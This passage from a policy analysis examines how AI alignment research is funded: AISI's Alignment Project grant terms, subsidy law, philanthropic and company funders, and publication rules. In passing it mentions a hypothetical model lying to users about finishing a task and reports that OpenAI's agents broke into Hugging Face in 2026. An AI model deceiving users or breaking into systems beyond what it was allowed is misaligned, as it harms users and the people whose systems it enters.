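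The projects that AISI funds directly are also short. It recommended four to six months for these, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. At an information session in August 2025, applicants objected that such short projects, starting about two weeks after the agreement was signed, left no time to recruit anyone. AISI replied that they could add recruitment time to their plans and that it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone. Even so, a six-month project is much easier for a team that already employs the right people.

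Short projects also fit poorly with the demand for innovation. A team can run a well-defined experiment in six months, but a new theory of how AI systems learn their goals could take years. Researchers may therefore choose questions they can answer quickly, which are more likely to lead to small improvements that companies would pay for anyway. The coalition's longer grants reduce this problem for the teams that receive them.

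The agreement adds to the pressure to choose projects that are unlikely to fail. DSIT reviews each project every month and can stop payments, or ask for money back, if it is not satisfied with progress towards the agreed targets. Either side can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), compared with three months under DSIT's standard terms. A university that hires a researcher for the project therefore risks having to pay the salary itself if the grant ends early.

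Such close supervision addresses Arrow's worry about keeping researchers efficient. But public funding is also supposed to relieve researchers of the risk of failure, and monthly targets return some of that risk to them. How much they return depends largely on how a team and its sponsor write the targets. A team can meet a target to run an experiment even when the result is disappointing, but if the target is a method that works, the team could lose its grant over an honest failure.

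### The subsidy-control condition

Britain's Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits how far public bodies can subsidise enterprises, so that the government does not give some companies an unfair advantage over others. AISI describes enterprises as organisations that offer goods or services on a market. A research institute that sells AI models may be an enterprise, but a university that does fundamental research without commercial sales is not.

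The law affects the Alignment Project in two ways. An enterprise may be ineligible if it has already received more than £315,000 in small public subsidies over three financial years. Every organisation that takes DSIT's money must also accept that the funded work is not an economic activity. DSIT calls this a fundamental condition of the grant and requires recipients to ensure that the money does not end up supporting any economic activity they carry out.

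DSIT could fund a university team's research into a training method that makes chatbots less likely to deceive their users. A developer might then ask for £1 million to retrain its own chatbot with that method. Because the developer sells access to the chatbot, the retraining would almost certainly count as economic activity, which DSIT could not fund under the agreement. The programme can therefore pay for the discovery of a safety method but not for a company's use of it in a product, a legal boundary close to the one between fixed and recurring costs.

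The rule against paying recurring costs fits the argument for public funding in one respect: paying one developer's recurring costs would give it an advantage over its rivals, which subsidy law is meant to prevent. But the rule also excludes the costs most likely to stop a developer from using a safety method. Covering those costs would take a different policy, such as a payment open to every developer on the same terms, and the government would have to design it to comply with subsidy law.

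Companies can still take part in the Alignment Project through its private funders, who may invest in a business in return for a stake in it. These investors profit when the company does well, so they may not want its rivals to get the results for free. Even under DSIT's grants, the recipient owns the results, though the government receives a licence to use them.

### The second round

When AISI announced the 60 awards, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026, but they did not open then. AISI now says on the programme's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run further academic grant programmes. It gives no reason there and does not name a replacement.

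A shortage of applicants is an unlikely explanation, since the first round attracted more than 13 applications for every award. The government also continued to support AISI, announcing an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026, more than four times the Alignment Project's whole budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes this money as paying for testing, research and the development of technical standards. It does not mention grants to outside researchers, so AISI might spend all of the money on its own work.

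The gap matters because alignment research probably needs more than one round of funding, especially if each new generation of AI needs its own methods, as Leike thinks possible. A team that started a six-month project in February 2026 would have finished in August with no second round to apply to, even if its results were promising. Some of those researchers came from other fields and could go back to them. Universities are also less likely to hire permanent staff for a subject when they can't tell whether the grants will continue.

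### Other British programmes

The Alignment Project was one of several British programmes. The table compares the main ones.

| Programme | What it pays for | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (AISI and partners) | Research on aligning and controlling AI systems | £27 million in total; £50,000 to £1 million per project | 60 projects funded; similar programme unlikely in 2026 |
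| Challenge Fund (AISI) | Research on safeguards, misuse and other security problems | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Opened in March 2025 |
| Systemic Safety Grants (AISI) | Research on protecting society from the effects of AI | £8.5 million in total; £4 million in the first phase | 20 projects selected; closed to applications |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | Mathematical methods for making AI systems safe | £59 million at launch | Open funding listed |

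The Systemic Safety Grants were AISI's first grant scheme. AISI's *Grants* describes their purpose as making society more resilient to the risks of AI, for example when financial markets, hospitals or electricity grids come to rely on it. The budget figures come from Granted AI, a company that lists grants for applicants. These projects have little effect on the alignment tax. For example, a study of how trading programs could set off a market crash may help a bank or a regulator, but it does not reduce a developer's cost of aligning a model.

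The Challenge Fund is closer to developers' own problems because it supports research on strengthening the safeguards that stop people from misusing AI systems. It uses the same two-stage process and monthly payments as the Alignment Project. AISI also asks applicants for research that would not happen without the grant. This is the right requirement for a funder that wants to avoid paying for work a company would have done anyway, but applicants have an obvious reason to say they meet it, and reviewers can rarely check.

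The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure. Its Safeguarded AI programme supports the kind of exploratory work that Trout expects insurers to neglect. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. For example, engineers might prove that software controlling a power grid can never exceed a safe load, whatever instructions it receives, whereas testing can show only that the software stayed within the limit when tested.

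ARIA is also more flexible than AISI about equipment. Its *Eligible expenditure guidance* allows it to pay the full price of an item that will last about as long as the project, or a share of the price if the item will be useful for much longer. A team that needs its own specialised hardware could therefore get funding from ARIA that AISI's rules do not allow.

Public funders need developers to trust that they will not favour one company. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to the minister for AI about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, who had accepted a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and questioned whether ARIA's safeguards were strong enough. She also asked how the government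 would prevent Anthropic from learning commercially valuable information through ARIA's funding. She did not allege that anyone had shared such information, but a rival developer might hesitate to work with ARIA's researchers if it thought Anthropic would hear about the results first.

Much of Britain's new spending on AI safety pays for defences against AI instead of safer AI systems. The October 2026 package includes £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in computer systems. HM Treasury set aside £25 million of the cyber defence money for a fund to support British companies and researchers, nearly as much as the Alignment Project's total funding.

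Spending on defences has the advantage that it can work without the developers' cooperation. If the government finds and repairs a weakness in a hospital's computers, the hospital is safer whichever AI model an attacker uses, and no developer has to accept a slower or more expensive product. But such defences only cover threats somebody has thought of, and they do nothing to make an AI system pursue what its users intend.

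### Other countries

Governments can free-ride on each other's alignment research. The temptation may be strongest for a small country with no frontier developers, which might receive little of the benefit of the research it funds. The Alignment Project partly addresses this problem by pooling money. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research backed it from the start, and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined later. Canada also has its own programme, and in 2024 it announced C$50 million over five years for its institute.

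The pool still depends on voluntary contributions. No American government agency appears on AISI's list of partners, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies and would be among the main users of a new alignment method.

The United States has funded some safety research directly. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research, opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with part of the money coming from philanthropists. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended a new programme on interpretability, control and robustness (an AI system's ability to keep working properly when somebody tries to trick it). Alignment researchers study all three subjects, but the plan did not provide a budget for the programme.

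The plan proposed that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's research agency, lead the programme. DARPA has money and experience with risky projects, and it often funds university researchers who publish their work. But military funders have more reason than civilian ones to keep results secret, which may be why Fieldhouse and Mertens found so little benefit from defence research. If DARPA kept a new method for controlling AI agents secret, the armed forces might be safer, but commercial developers would have to rediscover it themselves.

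## How philanthropic and company funding works

A philanthropist can pay for things that AISI's grants exclude, such as setting up a new research institute, and can decide within weeks. Private donors do not have to justify each choice to taxpayers, so they can also bet more money on a single idea. The largest private donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

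### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people for the field. The organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

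Coefficient usually looks for projects itself instead of waiting for applications. One exception was its February 2025 call for technical safety proposals, which covered 21 research areas. Coefficient expected to spend about $40 million on it over five months, slightly more than the Alignment Project's whole budget.

A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and Coefficient approved $10 million for him 12 days after their first conversation. The Alignment Project, by contrast, announced its awards more than five months after its application deadline.

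But AISI was comparing more than 800 proposals, while Coefficient was judging one. Much of the time saved comes from not holding a competition, and a funder that works this way can easily miss good researchers it has never heard of. Not all philanthropists are quick, either. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports academic research, closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026 and promised decisions that summer. It had not announced any winners by 1 November, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey by Manifund, a non-profit that runs a grants website.

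Private donors are also less accountable than public funders. AISI published its selection criteria, and members of Parliament can question ministers about how public funders behave. Coefficient chooses what to disclose. Manifund found that Coefficient's public grants database was missing three of its best-known recent grants, worth more than $240 million together. Coefficient had announced all three elsewhere, but anyone who relied on the database would have badly underestimated its spending.

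### The grant to Resolution

The largest of the missing grants was $160 million for Resolution, a non-profit that started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, leads the organisation. Its other founders come from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. The departures from AISI may help explain why the Alignment Project's second round did not open that summer, but AISI has not said so.

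The grant is worth about £119 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift to the Alignment Project. That is more than four times the £27 million the Alignment Project shared among 60 teams, and almost exactly what the British government added to AISI's budget in October 2026.

Resolution can count on $108 million of the money. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Both conditions concern whether Resolution can use more money, and neither requires its ideas to work, but a team funded by DSIT can lose its grant if it misses its targets. Resolution says that all its research bets could fail, and that good evidence that alignment is very hard would be a useful result. Coefficient has therefore taken on most of the risk of failure, which is what Arrow thought a funder of basic research should do.

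Resolution criticizes developers' safety research as mostly reactive. Suppose a company finds in testing that its model lies to users about having finished a task. The company can retrain the model until the lies stop, but it still won't know whether the model will lie about a much longer task that nobody tested. Resolution calls for principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well where developers can't easily check.

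One of its approaches builds on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about a question, each pointing out the other's mistakes, and a less capable judge decides who is right. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones. They can try to prove that, under certain assumptions, enough training of this kind makes unsafe behaviour very unlikely. But a proof that honesty is the best strategy in a debate is of little use if training never leads the systems to that strategy.

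Timaeus works on that second problem. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how a network's behaviour develops during training. This might help developers decide when to step in to influence a model, but it can't help them decide what behaviour to aim for, as debate might. Resolution put the two groups into one organisation largely because each has part of what the other needs. Resolution hopes to bring the way companies train models closer to the conditions under which the proofs hold, though it does not expect to prove that real neural networks are safe.

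Resolution thinks academic research moves too slowly because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years. Separate groups that share ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years. Resolution plans to have between 40 and 80 staff two years after its launch, many of them in the same building, with AI systems helping with mathematics and experiments. This is expensive because Resolution needs chips and paid access to the best models, and it offers salaries well above those at universities and other non-profits, though it can't match the shares that developers give their staff.

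Resolution is not confident that automated research will work in time, because AI systems make mistakes, some of which are very hard to catch when the work depends on judgement. Experienced alignment researchers are also scarce. Resolution admits that it may hire people whom other new institutes need, and it does not plan to train beginners who would need a lot of supervision. Some of the $160 million will therefore pay for research that would otherwise have happened elsewhere.

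Irving's team could have joined a developer instead, which would have given it easier access to the newest models. It stayed outside partly so that it could warn the public more freely if it found only obstacles. It also believes that safety teams inside companies have settled on too few approaches.

The argument that funded research spares every developer a cost depends on whether Resolution shares what it finds. Resolution says it will publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could help people do harm. It describes this as its own policy, not a condition of the grant, so it could change it.

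Philanthropists can also take risks with small sums. In August 2023 four people giving away money through Manifund put $143,000 into starting Timaeus, which three years later became part of Resolution. Manifund chose this success for an appeal for donations, and it doesn't show how many similar grants failed, but a funder that makes many small grants needs only a few to turn out this well.

### Smaller philanthropic funders

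Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. Its grants go mainly to universities. Three researchers at Ohio State University received $500,000, according to the university's *Event Recap*. *Event Recap* also lists a 2026 call offering $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and correct deceptive behaviour in language models. AISI offers grants of similar size.

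The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a group of part-time evaluators to recommend grants, which wealthy donors then fund. It recommended $34 million across 88 grants in 2025 and $63 million across 115 in its main round of 2026. For urgent requests, about 40 people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 to approve grants outside the main round. The donors make the final decisions. In October 2026, SFF objected to a researcher's public statements and withdrew a grant it had recommended for that researcher.

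Many research groups seek money from several funders so that losing one won't force them to close. FAR.AI, a non-profit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had five principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. It argued that this diversity would protect its independence and help it survive changes in funding. But nearly all the money came from Coefficient, which made a single three-year grant of $28.7 million in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. FAR.AI could have carried on with most of its plans if the other four had withdrawn, but not if Coefficient had.

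### Developers as donors

Frontier developers also fund outside research. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund, worth a little over $10 million, through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, with help from several philanthropists. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million of the fund. Most of these projects measure what AI systems can do or how well their safeguards hold up. SecureBio, for example, tests whether AI agents could carry out tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm. If a test of this kind is good, every developer can use it instead of designing its own.

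The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund at first. When Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, so the companies' own association now runs a fund that pays people to examine the companies' products. Manifund found no new grants in 2026 and concluded that the fund was winding down.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds. OpenAI also wants somebody to be working on different ideas in case today's methods stop working. This reasoning is close to the economists' case for funding exploratory research.

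OpenAI also says that its money does not influence how AISI selects projects. This is credible because AISI already had a pool of expert-reviewed proposals, and the gift let it fund more of them. But the Alignment Project allows its funders to score applications by their own criteria, so OpenAI stayed out of the selection by choice. Its promise does not cover the project's other corporate backers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among them.

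Google DeepMind took a more active part in a 2026 call for research on multi-agent safety, helping to choose the subject as well as fund the work. Multi-agent safety deals with what happens when many AI agents interact. For example, pricing agents at two rival shops might learn to keep prices high without being told to. Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation together offered up to $10 million, in awards of up to $1 million.

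Some companies give their own products instead of cash. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, promised British researchers computing power it values at $250 million over five years. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adjusting AI models. Such gifts are useful to academics who can't afford large experiments. They also cost the donor less than their list price and get researchers used to the donor's tools.

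### Should the companies pay?

There is a good case that developers should help pay for safety research, because they will use the results and their products create much of the risk. If taxpayers cover the whole cost, they are subsidising some of the most valuable companies in the world. In the example of the $100 million safety method, five developers could have split the cost and each gained more than it paid.

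Donors may influence what researchers study and what they are willing to say. A company can have this effect even without a seat on the selection panel, because a researcher who hopes for another grant may decide not to start a project that could embarrass the company. This kind of influence is hard to detect because there is no paper to examine.

How much this matters depends on the research. If a company pays for a new training method, rival teams can test it on their own models. An investigation of the company's conduct is much harder to check, because few outsiders see the evidence. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, OpenAI let a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research help investigate. Readers have to take much of that investigation on trust. It helps that Redwood has another source of income, since Coefficient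 has recommended more than $70 million for it over two years.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that philanthropic funding is less independent of AI companies than it looks. Much of the new philanthropic money that safety groups hope for will come from people who own shares in these companies. If the shares lose value, donations will fall too, so a damaging investigation could reduce funding for safety groups.

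Some donors have tried to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. Coefficient also invests in some AI companies and by default gives the shares to a malaria charity. The Astralis Foundation, a funder based in Britain and Sweden, goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. If every funder did that, safety research would lose many of its most likely donors.

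Company money is probably safest in a common fund where somebody other than the donor companies picks the projects, and least suitable for investigating those companies. The AI Safety Fund started close to being a fund of this kind but has since moved away from that model.

The small size of the donations is a bigger problem than the influence they give donors. R&D World puts Anthropic's spending on research and development at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends $10 million, roughly what four companies and several philanthropists put into the AI Safety Fund, in less than five hours. Voluntary funding also lets companies free ride on research that others fund, which a compulsory fee like the one in Trout's insurance proposal would prevent. Such a fee would also make it harder for companies to influence research, because a company that disliked a finding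 could not respond by giving less.

### How much outside money there is

Manifund's survey is the best recent source on who pays for AI safety work outside AI companies. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
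| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

These totals are rough. They include policy work, training courses and events as well as technical research. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is $351 million instead of $409 million because it draws the boundary of AI safety differently. The totals count some money twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, which then makes its own grants. They can also count a three-year grant in full in the year the funder makes it, so recipients will spend the money more slowly than the table suggests.

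The second column is a forecast, and parts of it are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has not published a list of its safety grants, so Manifund estimated the $250 million from the foundation's plans. Those plans also cover protection against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people, so alignment will get only a share.

The table leaves out government programmes, Nvidia's computing power and what developers spend on their own safety teams. Adding the Alignment Project would raise the 2026 total by about 2%.

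Even with these uncertainties, funding has clearly jumped. *Announcing Trace* introduced a database that in August 2026 listed $2.8 billion of AI safety grants going back to 2003. Manifund, which runs the database, expects funding in 2026 alone to be about two-thirds of that total. It warns that AI sorted most of the grants by cause and that some totals are guesses, so the comparison shows only the rough scale of the change.

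Developers' budgets are still far larger than outside funding for safety research. Anthropic would spend the whole $1.85 billion in about five weeks at its rate for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, or 60 times the outside funding for that year. The OpenAI figure covers all its costs, including serving customers, so it overstates the research budget. Both companies' figures also combine their own safety research with other spending, so they don't show whether outsiders or companies spend more on safety.

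Most of the outside money comes from very few people. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the total expected for 2026. Moskovitz also paid for nearly half of SFF's main round in 2026, so a group with grants from both Coefficient and SFF may still depend on one person's money. Resolution has no other funder for now, though it hopes to find some once it has results.

The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried paid for, had promised money to many AI safety projects when his company collapsed in November 2022, and some of them never received it. Coefficient Giving has since been looking for more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that Coefficient directed over $200 million that year from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz, more than twice as much as the year before. That figure covers all of Coefficient's causes, on which it spent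 over $1 billion.

### Giving after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and its founders and staff have promised to give away a large part of their new wealth. The sums are far larger than any in the table, but how much will reach AI safety is still unknown.

The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the initial sale. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled who will get the money or when. The founders may also have to wait up to a year before they can sell most of their shares.

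The staff's pledges are closer to becoming donations. About half of Anthropic's employees are in a scheme where the company adds up to three shares for every share they pledge to charity. Canelakes cites an estimate of $23 billion for their pledges and $53 billion for the company's contribution. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but can hold the money for years before passing it to a charity.

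Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund looks unlikely to become a major funder of alignment research, because Anthropic reportedly intends to keep its AI safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving, perhaps to help people whose jobs are affected by AI (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). The company's other recent gifts also serve purposes other than alignment research. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, $150 million to a scheme that places people in non-profits to help the organisations use AI, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. It also gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which may affect the law but does not pay for research.

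Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, suggests treating the new wealth as a funnel: only part of it will be available to give, donors will give only part of that each year, and only part of what they give will go to AI safety. If donors gave away 5% a year of the $76 billion from Anthropic's staff and the company's matching shares, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $380 million a year, about a fifth of what Manifund expects for 2026. If they gave away 20% a year and a quarter went to AI safety, it would receive $3.8 billion a year. Nobody yet knows which is closer. Charities that fight poverty and animal suffering are hoping for the same money.

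The amount will also rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, which moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading. If AI advances faster than investors expect, the shares will probably rise, and donors will have more to give just when safety research is most urgent. But a fall in the price could force research groups to cut staff even if the models were no less dangerous.

By then, a shortage of people may be a tighter limit than money. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is already a shortage of its own staff, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Training an alignment researcher takes years, so a sudden large increase in donations could raise salaries well before it produced much more research.

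## Whether funded results are open to every developer

The case for public funding assumes that every developer can use the results a grant pays for. Academics usually publish their work without being required to, because their careers depend on it. But a funder can be sure of open results only by requiring them in the contract, and the British government's contract for the Alignment Project does not require them.

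### The Alignment Project's terms

Under DSIT's standard agreement, the recipient owns everything it produces during the project, including reports, databases and know-how. If a university team finds a way to detect when a chatbot is lying, the university can publish the method, patent it, sell it or do nothing with it. The team may spend grant money on publishing its results, but the agreement does not require it to publish them. The university has to license the results only to the government.

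The government's own licence is free and worldwide, and the university can't revoke it. DSIT may copy and publish the results and pass the same rights on to others. If the university didn't share its lie detector, DSIT could in principle release the method or allow developers to use it.

In practice this might be difficult. The licence is for "supporting other projects", which the agreement doesn't define, although it defines "use" broadly enough to include selling products to anybody. The licence also covers only work from the funded period. If the lie detector runs on software that the university wrote two years earlier, a developer would still need the university's permission to use that software.

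DSIT can publish only what it has. Recipients must send a final report, but AISI accepts papers, code, prototypes and several other kinds of output, so a team that promised a paper might never hand over its code. DSIT also has no duty to use its rights, or to offer them to every developer on equal terms.

The confidentiality clause is less of an obstacle, because it forbids recipients to disclose the government's confidential information, and the results belong to the recipients. This is less clear when a government expert has contributed ideas, because the definition of confidential information includes anything the two sides develop during the project. In their ordinary work, both sides may keep using techniques they learned during the project, as long as they don't reveal each other's confidential information or infringe each other's rights.

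DSIT may never have made a deliberate choice about publication. The British government's general grant template, *Grant Funding Agreement* (2025), has almost the same headings, so DSIT probably adapted a standard form. The version DSIT put online still contains a note in which one official asks another whether a clause needs changing.

When applicants asked whether they could publish, AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the project, and told them to check before releasing results. Someone also asked how the programme would make its results accessible to the public. In its written answer, AISI referred to the actionability test and admitted that "no specific operational measures to ensure accessibility were given".

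A requirement to publish would probably make little difference to successful university projects, because the researchers will want to publish anyway. It would matter more for failed projects. A team that spends £400,000 finding out that a promising method doesn't work has little reason to write a paper about it, and another team may then spend the same amount to learn the same thing. DSIT could prevent this cheaply by requiring every project to publish a short account of what it tried.

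### Funding in exchange for equity

AISI warned applicants that they might face further questions about commercial or sensitive information before they could publish if their project's private funders took a stake in the company.

Such a stake gains little value from a method that everyone can use for free. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a start-up has invented a safety method that five developers could use. After the cost of applying it to their own models, they would gain $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million. If the start-up publishes the method, all five use it and gain a total of $150 million, but the start-up earns nothing. It could instead sell licences at a single price, and each developer would buy one if the price was no more than its gain.

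| Price of a licence | Developers that buy | Start-up's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5 | $50 million |
| $20 million | 4 | $80 million |
| $30 million | 3 | $90 million |
| $40 million | 2 | $80 million |
| $50 million | 1 | $50 million |

The start-up earns most by charging $30 million for the method. At that price, two developers go without it, even though letting them use it would cost the start-up nothing. If the start-up published the method, an investor who owns a fifth of the company would lose an $18 million share of the revenue.

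Worse, one developer might offer the start-up more than $90 million to turn its rivals away if having the only safe model would win it enough customers. The method would then protect only the users of that developer's models.

Equity investment doesn't always lead to secrecy. Start-ups sometimes publish research to convince customers that their product works, or give software away and charge for support. They also have a strong reason to make a method easy for developers to use, which many academics lack. Since the investment comes from private funders, taxpayers aren't paying for any secrecy. But if only some developers can afford a safety method, it doesn't provide the shared benefit used to justify public funding.

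### Other public funders

AISI had set stronger terms in its first grant scheme, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, which funded research on protecting society from the effects of AI. Recipients kept ownership but had to release any software under an open-source licence and make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public. AISI therefore required openness for research that has little effect on the alignment tax but not for research meant to reduce it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, helped run the earlier scheme, which may explain the difference.

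UKRI (2026) requires the peer-reviewed articles it funds to be free to read from the day they appear, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the authors. Authors must also state where readers can find the data and other materials behind the article.

These rules apply to articles that a journal or conference has accepted. They don't require anyone to write an article, and they exclude preprints, the versions that researchers post online before peer review, which is how much AI research first appears. An author whose data nobody else is allowed to see can comply by saying so. The licence covers the article but not any patent on the method it describes, so a developer could read about the lie detector for free and still have to pay to use it.

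Researchers can also become obliged to share their results by using public equipment. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* sets out the terms for Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer whose purposes include AI safety research. Users own their results but must undertake to share the useful ones with the public, and they may not do research there for private or commercial gain. An Alignment Project team that ran its experiments on Isambard-AI would therefore have to share its useful results, which its grant does not require.

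ARIA has gone furthest towards openness. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from February of that year, offered £14.2 million for software that people and AI systems could use to build mathematical models and check proofs of safety. Teams had to:

- publish written work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it
- release code under two permissive open-source licences, so that users could choose whichever suited them
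- promise not to use any patents aggressively against others

If these terms applied to the lie detector, any developer could use it without asking or paying. ARIA wanted ideas to spread. It also hoped that many parties would one day use the software to check whether AI systems complied with international norms, and a government is unlikely to trust a checking tool that it can't inspect.

American law treats papers and inventions differently. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, non-profits and small companies keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. The government gets a free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. This would cover an army contractor that needed the lie detector for a military system, but not a company that wanted it for a commercial chatbot. DSIT's licence would be more useful to such a company because DSIT can pass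 it on to others.

Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a federal agency that funded an invention can force the patent's owner to license it to others, for example if the owner isn't trying to put the invention to practical use. No agency did so in the Act's first four decades. The rules for papers are more open. In 2022 the White House told federal agencies to ensure, by the end of 2025, that the articles they fund and the data behind them are free to access on publication.

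### Philanthropic terms

Philanthropists can set almost any terms they like. Foresight Institute's 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, offers money, offices and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin, and one of its goals is to keep AI-driven progress open. A goal like this may help a funder find people who want to share their work, but only a contract can require them to share it if they change their minds. Resolution's promise to publish also depends on trust, because its grant does not require openness.

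A strict duty to publish everything could do harm, because researchers sometimes have good reasons to keep a result private even when nobody stands to profit from it.

### Results that could help attackers

Researchers test a chatbot's safeguards by looking for ways around them. A paper that fully describes a successful method also shows people how to misuse the chatbot. Thinking Machines Lab points out that cyber skills have the same problem, because a model that can find and repair weaknesses can also help exploit them. But it suggests that skills such as detecting attacks may help defenders more, while skills such as evading detection help attackers more. If that is right, funders could require open publication of work on detection and allow exceptions for work on evasion.

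Sensitive results can often be published after a delay. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that an outsider could recover part of the inner workings of models from OpenAI and Google just by sending them queries. The researchers warned the companies first, and both changed their services before the paper came out. The paper gave nearly the whole result, but at OpenAI's request it left out one number describing the size of one of the company's models.

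Warning developers privately before publishing a weakness works when a few companies can repair it. It works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't repair the copies that people already have. Also, if researchers warn only the largest developers, smaller ones stay exposed until the paper appears.

ARIA once planned much more secrecy. In June 2025 another call for the same programme, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning part. The work was to be done in a secure environment, with measures against leaks of both the models and "concrete algorithmic ideas", because ARIA was concerned about what could happen if such powerful technology got out.

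ARIA's call shows that a funder can want secrecy without seeking profit. ARIA barred for-profit companies from applying, though they could set up separate non-profits to do so. It had no fixed rules on intellectual property, but applicants had to explain how they would decide what to patent, keep secret or release, and how they would prevent another organisation from gaining exclusive control of the results. ARIA later cancelled this part of the programme when it changed strategy, so the arrangement was never properly tested.

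### Work on confidential models

Some safety research needs an unreleased model, or access to the internals of a model that customers can only query. AISI, for example, has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. A developer that gives researchers this access can reasonably ask to check their paper and remove confidential details.

Suppose the university team tests its lie detector on a developer's unreleased model. Its paper might report how many lies the detector caught but not which part of the network it examined. A rival would learn that the method works, but not enough to copy it. DSIT's licence would not help, because the missing details belong to the developer, not the university.

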